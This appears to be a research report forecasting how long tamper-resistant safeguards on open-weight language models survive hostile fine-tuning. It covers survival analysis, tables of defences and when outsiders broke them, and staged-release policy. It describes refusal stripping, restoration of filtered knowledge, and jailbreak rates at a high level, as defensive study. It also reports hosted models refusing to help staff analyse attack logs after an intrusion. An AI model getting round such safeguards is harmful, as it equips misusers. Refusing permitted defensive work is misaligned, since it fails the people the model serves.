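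As of 2026, the best-supported estimate of how much fine-tuning a defence can withstand depends on what the defence protects. Filtering training data has held for about 10,000 steps, but that evidence comes from the filter's developers and covers small language models. Casper and colleagues found that defences added after training held for several hundred steps in outside tests, and Hossain and colleagues cite the same figure. For refusals, no defence in TamperBench both withstood a determined attacker and left the model useful.

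*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that this 10,000-step test cost about $200 in computing. The safeguard held, so removing it would cost at least $200 and take at least 17 hours of computing, but those minimums would not deter a serious attacker. If a model with 690 billion parameters needed the same number of steps, and the cost of each step grew in proportion to the model's size, the same test would cost about $20,000. But a larger model might need fewer or more steps to learn the missing subject, and according to the post, no known rigorous study had measured which.

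## Whether tamper-resistant training follows the pattern of copy protection

Copy protection has some four decades of history and tamper-resistant training only a few years. A forecaster who wants to use the longer record has to show that the two are alike in whatever determines how long a protection lasts. The argument that they are alike rests on five premises:

1. The defence stays as it was at release while attacks improve, so the hazard should rise with age.
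2. One successful attack serves everyone, because others can copy the result.
3. The lifetime depends on how many people are able to attack.
4. Reusable tools make many protections fail at about the same time.
5. Renewal restores protection, because the defender can replace a broken version with a new one.

The evidence for these five is uneven, and the last is mostly false for open-weight models. All five also depend on the attacker wanting something locked inside the product. That isn't the case when a developer has left the hazardous knowledge out of a model's training data, so the comparison with copy protection is weakest for these filtered models.

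### Improving attacks and the hazard

A model's weights do not change after release, but the cost of retraining them falls. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* combines two estimates by Epoch AI. Each year, computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these reduce the cost by a factor of 4.2 a year. Over three years, removing a safeguard becomes 74 times cheaper, or 2.7 times cheaper if only hardware improves. To keep the cost of removal above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard released today would have to cost about $740,000 to remove, or $27,000 with hardware improvements alone. The algorithmic estimate is for training models from scratch, so it may not apply to fine-tuning.

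Attackers also learn more about a defence that cannot change. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning in their developers' tests in August 2025. Six months later, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues varied the test settings and got a model with the strong filter to score above 60% on a public set of biology questions after an average of 126 steps (*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, 2026).

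Attacks can become cheaper and better without the hazard rising, because the hazard also depends on how many people try. If attempts on a model fall by three quarters in a year, the share that succeed has to quadruple to keep the hazard constant. Nobody seems to have measured how the hazard of a model safeguard changes with age. Refusals often fail too soon after release for the question to arise, and the Denuvo record shows long lulls and sudden waves instead of a steady rise. The evidence therefore supports the claim that attacks improve, but not that the hazard rises as a result.

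### One published copy, a thousand possible publishers

Tse and colleagues note that once one person has stripped a model of its refusals and shared the result, many others can use it. The thousands of repackaged copies on Hugging Face are strong evidence of this. The largest models are a partial exception. A cracked game runs on any PC that could run the original, but few people own the hardware to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so fewer people can use a stripped copy.

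Evidence is lacking for safeguards that filter out knowledge or make a model unlearn it, since none of the dated removals involves a public copy with that knowledge restored. Most people who publish altered models probably want a chatbot that does not refuse. Restoring weapons-related biology would also require suitable data, and publishing the result would risk a police investigation.

Open-weight models have far more attackers than copy protection does. For years only two people were known to be cracking Denuvo, whereas at least 1,055 accounts have published altered models. If each attacker worked independently and took 100 days on average to get to a particular product, the first of two would succeed after 50 days on average, and the first of 1,055 after a little over two hours. This exaggerates the difference, since most of those accounts published only one model. Counting only the 22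 most productive accounts gives an average of four and a half days.

The evidence supports the premise only weakly. Denuvo has protected many games for months or years, while the refusals of Qwen3.8-27B lasted about a day, a difference in the direction the premise predicts. But refusals are also much easier to remove than Denuvo, and this comparison cannot separate the two causes. A better test would compare the lifetimes of similar models before and after November 2025, when an automated tool brought in hundreds of new uploaders, but no one has published those lifetimes.

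The 1,055 accounts are also the wrong group to count for filtered models, because running an automated tool takes far less skill than assembling specialist texts and retraining a model on them. No one knows how many people have the skill and desire to do that. The forum post predicts that AI agents will take over much of the engineering. If so, the number of capable attackers could grow quickly without anyone learning new skills.

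### Shared tools and shared weaknesses

In 2026, one reusable bypass cut the time Denuvo's protection lasted on games from months to hours. The lifetimes of safeguards on released models have not fallen so abruptly. The automated tool of November 2025 nearly quadrupled the number of altered models produced each month, but refusals were already failing within days on popular models, so their lifetimes could not fall much further.

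Research on tamper resistance offers a closer parallel. In February 2026 Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences guarding hazardous biology knowledge, and each failed under at least one ordinary setting. At the most damaging setting, the average number of steps needed to defeat a defence ranged from 20 for the weakest to 126 for filtering, while an unprotected Llama model needed 10. Hossain and colleagues found that one set of attacks defeated every defence they tried. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, suggests that defences added during safety training may share common limits.

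This has a plausible explanation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes research finding that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. If several defences are wrappers around the same intact knowledge, a method that gets past one will often get past the others. The evidence thus supports common shocks among defences of this kind in the laboratory, though not yet among released models. A developer who stacks several such defences should not multiply their separate chances of failure, since they may all fail together.

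### Why renewal works differently

Denuvo can renew the protection of games already on sale as well as future ones, but a model developer can renew safeguards only for future models. As Tse and colleagues point out, an update to a downloaded model depends on its users installing it. The old version also stays in circulation.

Cracked games and models stripped of their safeguards both stay in circulation. The larger difference is how useful an old break remains once a new product comes out. A crack of last year's game is no use to someone who wants this year's, but a stripped copy of last year's model may do most of what a misuser wants. If the old model completes 70% of some set of hazardous tasks and the new one 75%, an intact safeguard on the new model withholds only five percentage points. If the old model completes 35% and the new one 70%, the safeguard withholds half of what the new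 model can do.

The evidence therefore contradicts the premise for models already in use. Renewal protects only what is new in each release, so it helps most when models are improving quickly.

### Knowledge that is absent, not locked

Refusal training blocks access to knowledge the model still has, and much unlearning seems to do the same. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from ever learning it. Tse and colleagues make the case for filtering most strongly, writing that a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". That is true, but a user can still teach the model the capability, and a forecast depends on how much effort that takes.

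A model trained on filtered data somewhat resembles an online game whose shared world runs on the publisher's server. Cracking the buyer's copy does not supply the server program, so somebody has to build a replacement. Likewise, removing a filtered model's refusals does not give it the knowledge it lacks. But the missing material is usually easier to obtain than a server program, because the publisher never distributes that program, while the material a developer filters out usually comes from papers and databases that other people can collect too.

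Split deployment, in which the developer publishes some of a model's layers and runs the others on its own computers, is a closer counterpart to the server game. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody knows how much harder this becomes as the model or the hidden portion grows. The constant traffic between user and server also slows the model down. Since users cannot run the whole model themselves, this is not an open-weight release in the usual sense.

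#### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The most direct measurements come from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, including viral sequences for some models and filtering them out for others. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The retrained models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

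The cost rose faster than the size of the model:

| Parameters | Computing needed to restore the ability (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

The forum post had proposed a simple formula for this relation and said that nobody had published the data to fit it:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k

Here C is the cost of removal for a model with N parameters, and C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀. From 150 million to 3 billion parameters, a 20-fold increase, the cost rises by a factor of 32 to 83, so k is about 1.2 to 1.5. If this scaling held at 40 billion parameters, the size of the genome model Evo 2, restoring the ability would cost roughly $900 to $3,600. This estimate is rough at best, because it extrapolates from three measurements to a different kind of model, more than ten times the size of the largest one tested.

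Filtering also left some of the viral ability in place. At 3 billion parameters, it made predictions about mutations in viral proteins noticeably worse on average, but most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and two other families showed almost none. The model had evidently inferred a good deal from related proteins. Language models may do something similar. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study of removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data.

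For the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter's effect would take less than $100 of computing. They treat the 10,000 steps as roughly what recovery requires, while the developers presented them as an attack that the filter withstood. The computing cost is low on either interpretation. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable set of texts and knows how to fine-tune a language model, and either could be harder to acquire than the computing.

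#### Does absence guarantee slow recovery?

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the idea that missing knowledge is slow to restore (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*). They point out that what a model contains at release and how quickly it learns are separate properties. To prove this, they constructed a mathematical example of a model that contains no information about a task but learns it in a single step.

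They also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. After a preparatory step that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, the filtered model scored 69.3% on the questions used for training, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. They conclude that filtering may have "little to no" effect on tamper resistance.

That claim is stronger than the results support. On questions that the models had not trained on, the prepared filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, and with only three runs of each it is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is real. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same questions, so some of the regained accuracy may come from exam technique rather than knowledge of biology. The same doubt applies to the 126 steps reported in February. But the mathematical argument does not depend on the test, and it means that a developer cannot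 conclude that recovery will be slow just because the knowledge is absent.

Developers may be able to deliberately slow relearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression of a subject throughout initial training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Larger models had a better balance between resistance and other abilities. If the same factor applied to the $100 estimate for *Deep Ignorance*, the cost would rise to about $2,000.

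All these figures describe an increase in the effort needed to remove safeguards, and none suggests that some fraction of safeguards is impossible to remove. Some models trained on filtered data may still keep their gaps in knowledge in practice, but only as long as nobody with the right data tries to fill them.

### Published defences and their first reported failures

For each of nine defences, the table lists the month it became public and the first report found of its failure that came from people other than its developers. Observation ends on 5 December 2026. "By" marks a date as an upper limit, because an earlier report may exist.

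| Defence | Published | First independent report of failure | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Noising | May 2024 | December 2024 (Qi and colleagues) | 7 months |
| Circuit breaking | June 2024 | By August 2025 (*Deep Ignorance*) | At most 14 months |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 (Qi and colleagues) | 4 months |
| Booster | September 2024 | By February 2026 (Hossain and colleagues) | At most 17 months |
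| Self-Degraded Defense | July 2025 | By February 2026 (Hossain and colleagues) | At most 7 months |
| Filtering whole documents (*Deep Ignorance*) | August 2025 | February 2026 (Rosati and colleagues), disputable | 6 months |
| Filtering words and word fragments | January 2026 | None found | More than 10 months, censored |
| SpecDef | February 2026 | None found | More than 9 months, censored |
| DETER | November 2026 | None found | About a month or less so far, censored |

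SpecDef, a defence that Rosati and colleagues proposed in February, made hostile fine-tuning break down at every setting they tried once they made it strong enough, and it hardly affected the model's ordinary abilities. But the same paper proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo SpecDef, along with a broad class of similar methods, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. SpecDef appears as censored despite this proof because nobody else has reported a failure. *Representation Noising* (2024) also disclosed a weakness in its own defence, reporting that applying it for longer could produce a model that was easy to attack.

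A Kaplan–Meier estimate that treats the upper limits as exact dates gives a median lifetime of 7 months. Rejecting the reported break of the *Deep Ignorance* filter, and so counting the filter as still intact after 15 months, doubles the median to 14 months. The median is not much use for forecasting because it depends so heavily on one disputable row.

The rows are not independent either, because four papers account for all six failures, two of them for two each. The lifetimes also depend on when somebody tested a defence, which may have little to do with its strength. Booster may have lasted longest because few people outside its field had heard of it, and "none found" may mean that nobody has tested the defence. What counts as failure also varies, since Booster failed against a full attack but did well on one model against the weaker kind that such defences were designed to resist.

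Above all, the table shows how long methods lasted in the research literature. Each lifetime ends when someone demonstrates a successful attack, whereas a forecast for a released model needs the date an altered copy became public. The table supports at most the conclusions that several prominent defences failed within months of the first serious attempt to break them, and that a new defence should not count as durable until outsiders have tried. Plotting survival against the attacker's effort would be more informative than using publication dates. *TamperTest*, a new testing framework, measures a model's behaviour throughout an attack instead of only before and after it, which is the kind of data needed to plot survival against training steps.

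### Is a higher cost enough?

Removing a well-made safeguard takes money, data, skill and persistence, and each requirement excludes some people. Many who would misuse a model are opportunists who will use whatever is at hand. A safeguard that takes a few thousand dollars and some weeks of work to remove would stop nearly all of them, and would also keep companies from weakening a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues, who broke two of the best-known defences, accept that such methods may still raise costs for attackers in some cases. They say a higher cost may well stop the average user but may not stop the most determined adversary. The protein results also suggest that removal becomes disproportionately expensive in larger models, which matter most. Even a safeguard that eventually fails gives others time to prepare.

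On the other side, Casper says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the state of the field, that any safeguard in the weights "can be undone with enough work". The proof about SpecDef supports this for defences that work by slowing down learning. The cost of removing a safeguard also has a ceiling, because nobody will pay more for that than to train a similar model from scratch. According to the forum post, training Evo 2 cost about $10 million. If training costs fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, the ceiling would be about $7,700 after five years, though it would still be $1.9 million on the hardware figure alone. A $10,000 bill is unlikely to deter someone prepared to pay for laboratory work. Most importantly, deterring most attackers achieves little if one of the others publishes a copy of the model without the safeguard.

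Both sides accept that safeguards raise costs and that none is unbreakable. They differ over how many people the cost has to deter. If n people would publish an altered copy, and the cost independently deters each of them with probability d, the chance that no copy appears is

dⁿ

A safeguard facing 1,055 potential publishers has almost no chance of surviving if it is 99% likely to deter each one, and only about a 35% chance if it is 99.9% likely to. With five potential publishers, it has about the same chance, 33%, if it is 80% likely to deter each one.

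Hundreds or thousands of people might publish a version of a model with its refusals removed, so making removal harder is unlikely to be enough unless it stops practically all hobbyists. For hazardous knowledge that a developer left out, the number of potential publishers may be small enough that a moderate increase in difficulty would matter. This is the best argument for making safeguards harder to undo, but nobody has measured that number. The argument also does not cover a well-funded group that restores the knowledge for its own use and publishes nothing.

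## Making a forecast for a new release, and what the delay is worth

A forecast for a new model combines what happened to similar models with what is different about this one. The record of removals is thin, so the arithmetic stays simple and the forecaster has to supply several inputs by judgement. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the event: which safeguard, which test an altered copy has to pass, and when the count of days begins.
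2. Choose comparable cases before looking up how long they lasted, and keep the ones that are still intact.
3. Set a prior, which is an estimate of the failure rate made before counting those cases, and decide how much weight it deserves.
4. Adjust for known differences, such as greater popularity or a model too large for home computers.
5. Add the risk of common shocks.
6. State a distribution, with a chance of survival at several dates.
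7. Score the forecast later, by a rule chosen now.

### Case A: refusal training only

This case is invented. A developer is about to publish a model whose only built-in safeguard is refusal training. The forecaster finds eight comparable models, all of which lost their refusals, and their lifetimes add up to 24 days. That is a hazard of 8/24, or one failure every three days. If the hazard is constant, the chance of surviving a week is

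S(7) = exp(−7 × 8/24) ≈ 10%

This estimate treats the hazard as known exactly, which eight cases cannot justify. The forecaster can instead spread probability over many possible hazards, using a gamma distribution. Its two parameters work like a tally. A prior worth *a* failures in *b* days becomes, after *d* more failures in *m* days, a tally of *a* + *d* failures in *b* + *m* days. Averaging the survival curve over all the possible hazards gives

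S(t) = ((b + m)/(b + m + t))^(a + d)

With a prior of one failure in three days, the tally is nine failures in 27 days, and

S(7) = (27/34)^9 ≈ 13%

The prior has the same rate as the data, so the extra three points come entirely from allowing for uncertainty in the rate. The relative difference is much larger over longer periods. The plain estimate gives about a 1 in 22,000 chance of survival to day 30, while the gamma estimate gives about 1 in 830.

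The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to case A | Chance of surviving a week |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| The prior is one failure in ten days | 19% |
| All eight models fell to one tool, so they count as only two independent cases | 18% |
| Every recorded lifetime is a day too long | 6% |
| The new model attracts half as many attempts | 33% |
| The list missed a ninth model, still intact after 60 days | 50% |

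The 50% forecast is too high, because eight quick failures and one long survival do not fit a constant hazard rate. If we treat the ninth model as evidence that about one safeguard in nine is durable, the forecast is roughly 22%. With either figure, overlooking that one survivor changes the forecast more than any reasonable choice of prior, so a forecaster's time is better spent checking that the list of models is complete than refining the formula.

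Two real releases resemble this case. The refusals of Qwen3.8-27B lasted about a day. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says that GLM-5.3's weights were published on 28 August, and a start-up released an altered version on 31 August. If that version counts as a removal, GLM-5.3's refusals lasted at most three days.

### Case B: a tamper-resistant model

This case is invented too. The developer has trained the model to resist tampering. The forecaster puts the durable fraction at 20% and expects the other 80% of such safeguards to last 60 days on average, with a constant hazard. The chance of surviving 180 days is then

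S(180) = 0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−180/60) ≈ 24%

Now add a common shock, a new method that defeats every model of this kind. If such methods arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance that none arrives within 180 days is exp(−0.5 × 180/365), or 78%. The safeguard has to survive both the ordinary attempts and the shock, so the two chances multiply:

S(t) = [0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−t/60)] × exp(−0.5 × t/365)

This gives a forecast survival probability of 90% at one week, 66% at 30 days, 19% at 180 days and 12% at one year. The last factor never stops falling, so the 20% are durable only against existing methods. The median lifetime is about 52 days, but the mean is about 190 days because a few safeguards would last for years. Quoting only the mean would mislead a developer planning for the first two months.

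Halving and doubling each input shows which one matters, and the answer depends on the date.

| Input | Range tried | Survival at 30 days | At 180 days | At two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable fraction | 10% to 40% | 62% to 73% | 11% to 34% | 4% to 15% |
| Mean life of the others | 30 to 120 days | 47% to 79% | 16% to 30% | 7% in both cases |
| Common shocks a year | 1 to 0.25 | 63% to 67% | 15% to 21% | 3% to 12% |

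The mean life matters most in the first month. By day 180 the durable fraction matters most, and after two years the shock rate matters nearly as much as the durable fraction.

The most important input at six months also has the least evidence behind it. The dated removals all concern refusals, and laboratory tests measure training steps instead of days. A forecaster who thinks 0% as plausible as 40% should say so, since those values give 4% and 34% at day 180. Denuvo offers a rough precedent for the shock rate. Its crack times changed direction about once every two years, and about half of those changes shortened the times, which suggests a rate of 0.25 a year. However, methods for altering AI models may well develop faster than methods for cracking games.

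The forecast should change as time passes. If people have been trying to remove a safeguard and it is still intact on day 180, it is probably one of the durable ones, and its chance of lasting another 180 days is about 66%.

### Why forecasts for many models fail together

Suppose ten developers each release a model like the one in case B. On average, 1.9 of the ten safeguards will be intact at day 180. If the ten lifetimes were independent, the chance that none survived would be about 13%. But the shock hits all ten safeguards or none, which raises the chance to 27%. With a hundred models, the chance that none survived would be about one in a billion if the lifetimes were independent, but it is 22% with the shared shock.

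Uncertainty about the durable fraction has the same effect. A forecaster might put it at 20% because two in ten such safeguards are durable, or because they don't know whether the training method works and consider 0% and 40% equally likely. For a single model, the forecast is 19% in both cases. For ten models using the same method, the chance that no safeguard survives is 27% in the first case and 45% in the second.

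A government that relies on many protected models is therefore less secure than the separate forecasts suggest. It would be safer if ten developers used ten different methods than if all ten used the best one, provided the methods do not share a weakness.

### Scoring forecasts while some safeguards are intact

Waiting for every safeguard to fail would delay scoring indefinitely, and scoring only the failures would favor pessimistic forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) solves this by cutting off the forecast at the same point as the observation. If a safeguard was intact when observation ended on day 180, the score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to survival beyond day 180, not on how it divided that probability among later dates.

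For the logarithmic score, where lower is better, this gives two cases:

score = −ln f(y) if somebody removed the safeguard on day y

score = −ln S(y) if it was still intact on day y, when observation ended

Here f(y) is roughly the probability that the forecast gave to that day, and lower scores are better. In case A, if removal comes on day 2, the plain estimate scores 1.77 and the gamma estimate 1.81, so the plain estimate does slightly better despite being overconfident. If the safeguard is still intact on day 30, the plain estimate scores 10.0 and the gamma estimate 6.7.

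A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that an extension of the logarithmic score to censored data is proper. In its comparison on real datasets, the extensions of the logarithmic and Brier scores performed best.

The Brier score suits a question with a fixed date, such as whether a safeguard will last 180 days. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Censoring complicates the score because early failures are easier to observe than long survivals. In an example with 100 safeguards, 80 fail on day 10 and 20 last beyond day 180. Between those dates, observers lose track of half of all models for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. They record all 80 failures but only 10 of the 20 survivors, so failures make up 89%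 of the known outcomes instead of 80%. The version of the score that Jonkers and colleagues derive gives each early failure a weight of one half, the chance that observers would have followed the model to day 180. The weighted count is 40 failures and 10 survivors, so failures again make up 80%.

Like the survival curve, the correction is valid only if censoring is unrelated to risk after accounting for known characteristics. Observers who stop checking unpopular models would break this condition, since those models probably keep their safeguards longest. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) reviews simulations in which the usual weighted Brier scores gave a wrong forecast a better score than the true one when censoring depended on the characteristics of the case. Jonkers and colleagues also found that rankings could reverse when the weights came from the forecast being evaluated. The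 simplest precaution is to set one closing date for all models before the first release and keep checking every model until then.

Forecasts can be scored only against outcomes observed so far. If two forecasts agree for the first year, but one then levels off at 20% survival and the other falls to zero, they receive identical scores after a year. A good score at that point is therefore no evidence that some fraction of safeguards will last indefinitely. An evaluator should also group failures caused by the same new method, so that one missed event does not count as ten bad forecasts.

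### What a delay is worth

A game earns most of its money early, so a few weeks of protection can be enough for its publisher. But a model's hazardous ability does not diminish as its sales fall. Instructions that would help someone attack a hospital network in March would still help in September, unless something else has changed.

One thing that can change is the defence. Suppose that misuse of the stripped model would do a certain amount of harm per day, and that defenders halve this amount every 180 days by fixing weaknesses. A safeguard that lasts T days then prevents this share of the total harm:

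1 − 2^(−T/180)

A delay of three days prevents about 1% of the harm, 60 days prevents 21%, and 180 days prevents half. Averaged over the whole forecast, the safeguard in case A prevents about 1% of the harm and the one in case B about 29%. If defenders do nothing, a 60-day delay prevents only 60 days of harm.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how defenders used such a delay. In April 2026 their employer, Anthropic, restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which has similar skills, was released with open weights at the end of August. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, though Anthropic competes with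 Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in the comparison. The defenders had been finding around 2,000 vulnerabilities a month. At that rate, a safeguard that lasted three days would have given them time to find about 200 more, and one that lasted 60 days about 4,000 more, although not everyone would have fixed them by then.

The competition can also change. When a better model appears, the old one matters less, because defenders can use the new model and attackers may prefer it. Removing the old model's safeguards after that adds little harm. But total risk falls only if the new model is well protected or helps defenders more than attackers. A stronger open-weight model without working safeguards makes the old safeguards irrelevant but may not reduce total risk.

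### Commey's model of who gets access first

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* examines whether withholding a model delays the right people. It distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, who can look for a substitute elsewhere; opportunists, who mostly use whatever is public; and the many defenders who maintain and protect software. If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a random time T_S and defenders at a random time T_D. Both times are exponentially distributed, with constant hazards λ_S and λ_D.

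Each group may have several routes to a substitute, such as theft, a rival's release, or training a model on the outputs of a hosted one. The first route to succeed is the one that counts, so the rates add up:

λ_S = λ_theft + λ_rival + λ_outputs + …

If theft succeeds on average once every four years, imitation once every two years and a rival release happens once a year, together they occur 1.75 times a year, and the mean wait for the first is about seven months. Blocking theft completely would lengthen that wait only to eight months. A developer can therefore spend heavily on blocking one route and gain little extra time.

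Withholding gives adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. For example, a state agency may find a substitute within months while a small hospital waits for years. In one of Commey's examples, however, defenders obtain substitutes much faster than adversaries, and release adds about 3.7 times as much expected capability to the adversaries after a year.

To gain a head start, selected defenders receive the model first. They must finish deploying their protection, at time T_P, before adversaries find a substitute and before the scheduled public release at time τ:

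T_P < min(T_S, τ)

If T_P is exponential too, with rate μ, the probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat adversaries in a race without a deadline. If defenders are slow, a long window helps them little. With μ = 0.5 and λ_S = 4 a year, they succeed only 11% of the time with a whole year of exclusive access, and removing the deadline would not raise this above one in nine.

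The model does not include a lifetime for safeguards. It assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them immediately and that opportunists remain deterred to a fixed degree, 62% in the main example. But the formula can include removal as another competing route. Under Commey's illustrative rates, defenders need 146 days on average and adversaries find a substitute after about 384. If the weights are public and the safeguard can never fail, defenders win the race 72% of the time. They win 33% of the time with the safeguard in case B and 2% with the one in case A.

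Safeguards can also slow down defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. When the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models, the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. An open-weight model with safeguards that nobody could remove would have the same drawback, so longer-lasting safeguards are not purely beneficial.

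Commey compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards is best in 44% of them, giving defenders the model before others in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These figures are shares of the chosen combinations, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges used for the assumptions. Controlled access is best in 8% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones.

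For forecasting, the model's biggest omission is the common shock, an event that affects several groups at once. The model assumes that the groups find substitutes independently and explicitly rules out such events. But one strong open-weight release gives every adversary and every defender a substitute on the same day. For a single model, a forecaster can account for this by adding the rate of such shocks to λ_S. For a country that counts on head starts in several fields, this is not enough, because a single event can end all of them. Commey suggests replacing the constant hazards with Weibull curves or with separate hazards for each route. Either would help with timing, but would not by itself link the times at which different groups find substitutes.

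### Assuming removal on day zero

A developer can also avoid the forecast by assuming that the safeguards fail on the day of release and asking whether the model would be acceptable without them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports such an assessment.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they produced private versions of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, and trained some of them further in biology or cybersecurity. They tested whether any version reached what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological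 threats.

None of the altered versions of gpt-oss reached OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, according to the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI mainly compared them with o3, its closed model, which it had already placed below that threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal on average, and gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's best open-weight model of the time. In cybersecurity, no version did better than o3, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

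The tests probably understate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try putting back the hazardous documents filtered out before training, so a patient attacker might do better. But they also did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so the comparison exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

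That added amount, the marginal risk, can mislead over a series of releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases compound. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, each increase looks modest, but the total risk rises by 63%. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

For case A, the day-zero assumption is wrong by about three days, which hardly matters. For case B, it ignores a median lifetime of 52 days, which could be a serious mistake if the model has large benefits and defenders need only a month. Whether a forecast is needed depends on the result of the worst-case test. If the stripped model is acceptable, the safeguard's lifetime does not affect the decision. If the stripped model would be dangerous for many years, a 19% chance that the safeguard lasts six months is no reason to publish the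 model. The forecast can change the decision only between these extremes, when the danger is temporary and somebody has a credible plan to reduce it by a certain date.

Tse and colleagues' framework has a similar rule, recommending full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for the stripped and maliciously retrained versions too. For models with higher but tolerable risk, they recommend restricted or staged release. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one.

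### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights last, if at all. In an early example, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse. Mira Murati, who worked there at the time, now leads Thinking Machines, which released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

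Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access to a model in stages, such as monitored access through an API, fine-tuning on the company's own computers, and early access for vetted defenders. Access should widen only when the evidence supports it. A model that is too risky to release today may become acceptable once defences improve. The company judged that Inkling did not need this staged approach. Its own tests, a worst-case fine-tuning study and checks by four outside organisations indicated that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

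The advantage of staging is that the developer controls the delay. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for 14 days. KIberblick reports that it did so because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and the company wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. By the dates above, the safeguards lasted at most three days after the weights were published, so the hold probably delayed unprotected access for longer than the safeguards did.

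Two weeks is still short for defenders. With Commey's illustrative rates, a 14-day window gives them a 9% chance of deploying their protection in time, compared with 42% for 90 days and 66% for 264 days, which is how long OpenAI took with GPT-2. The real rates are unknown and surely differ between a web browser that updates itself overnight and a power station's control system.

Releasing a model in stages can also improve the forecast somewhat. Monitored access shows what people try to do with the model and how they get around its refusals, but nobody outside the company can alter the weights. Hosted fine-tuning is closer to an open release, because customers' data change the weights while the company monitors the process. But the people most capable of removing a safeguard have good reason to wait until they can download the weights and to keep their methods to themselves, so a trial period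 with no sign of a successful attack should change the forecast only a little.

Thinking Machines also wants the stages to move quickly enough for the defensive lessons to stay relevant. Competition also limits how long a delay is useful. If another company publishes an equally capable model with weaker safeguards 60 days into a 90-day hold, the last 30 days protect almost no one while still keeping the weights from honest users.
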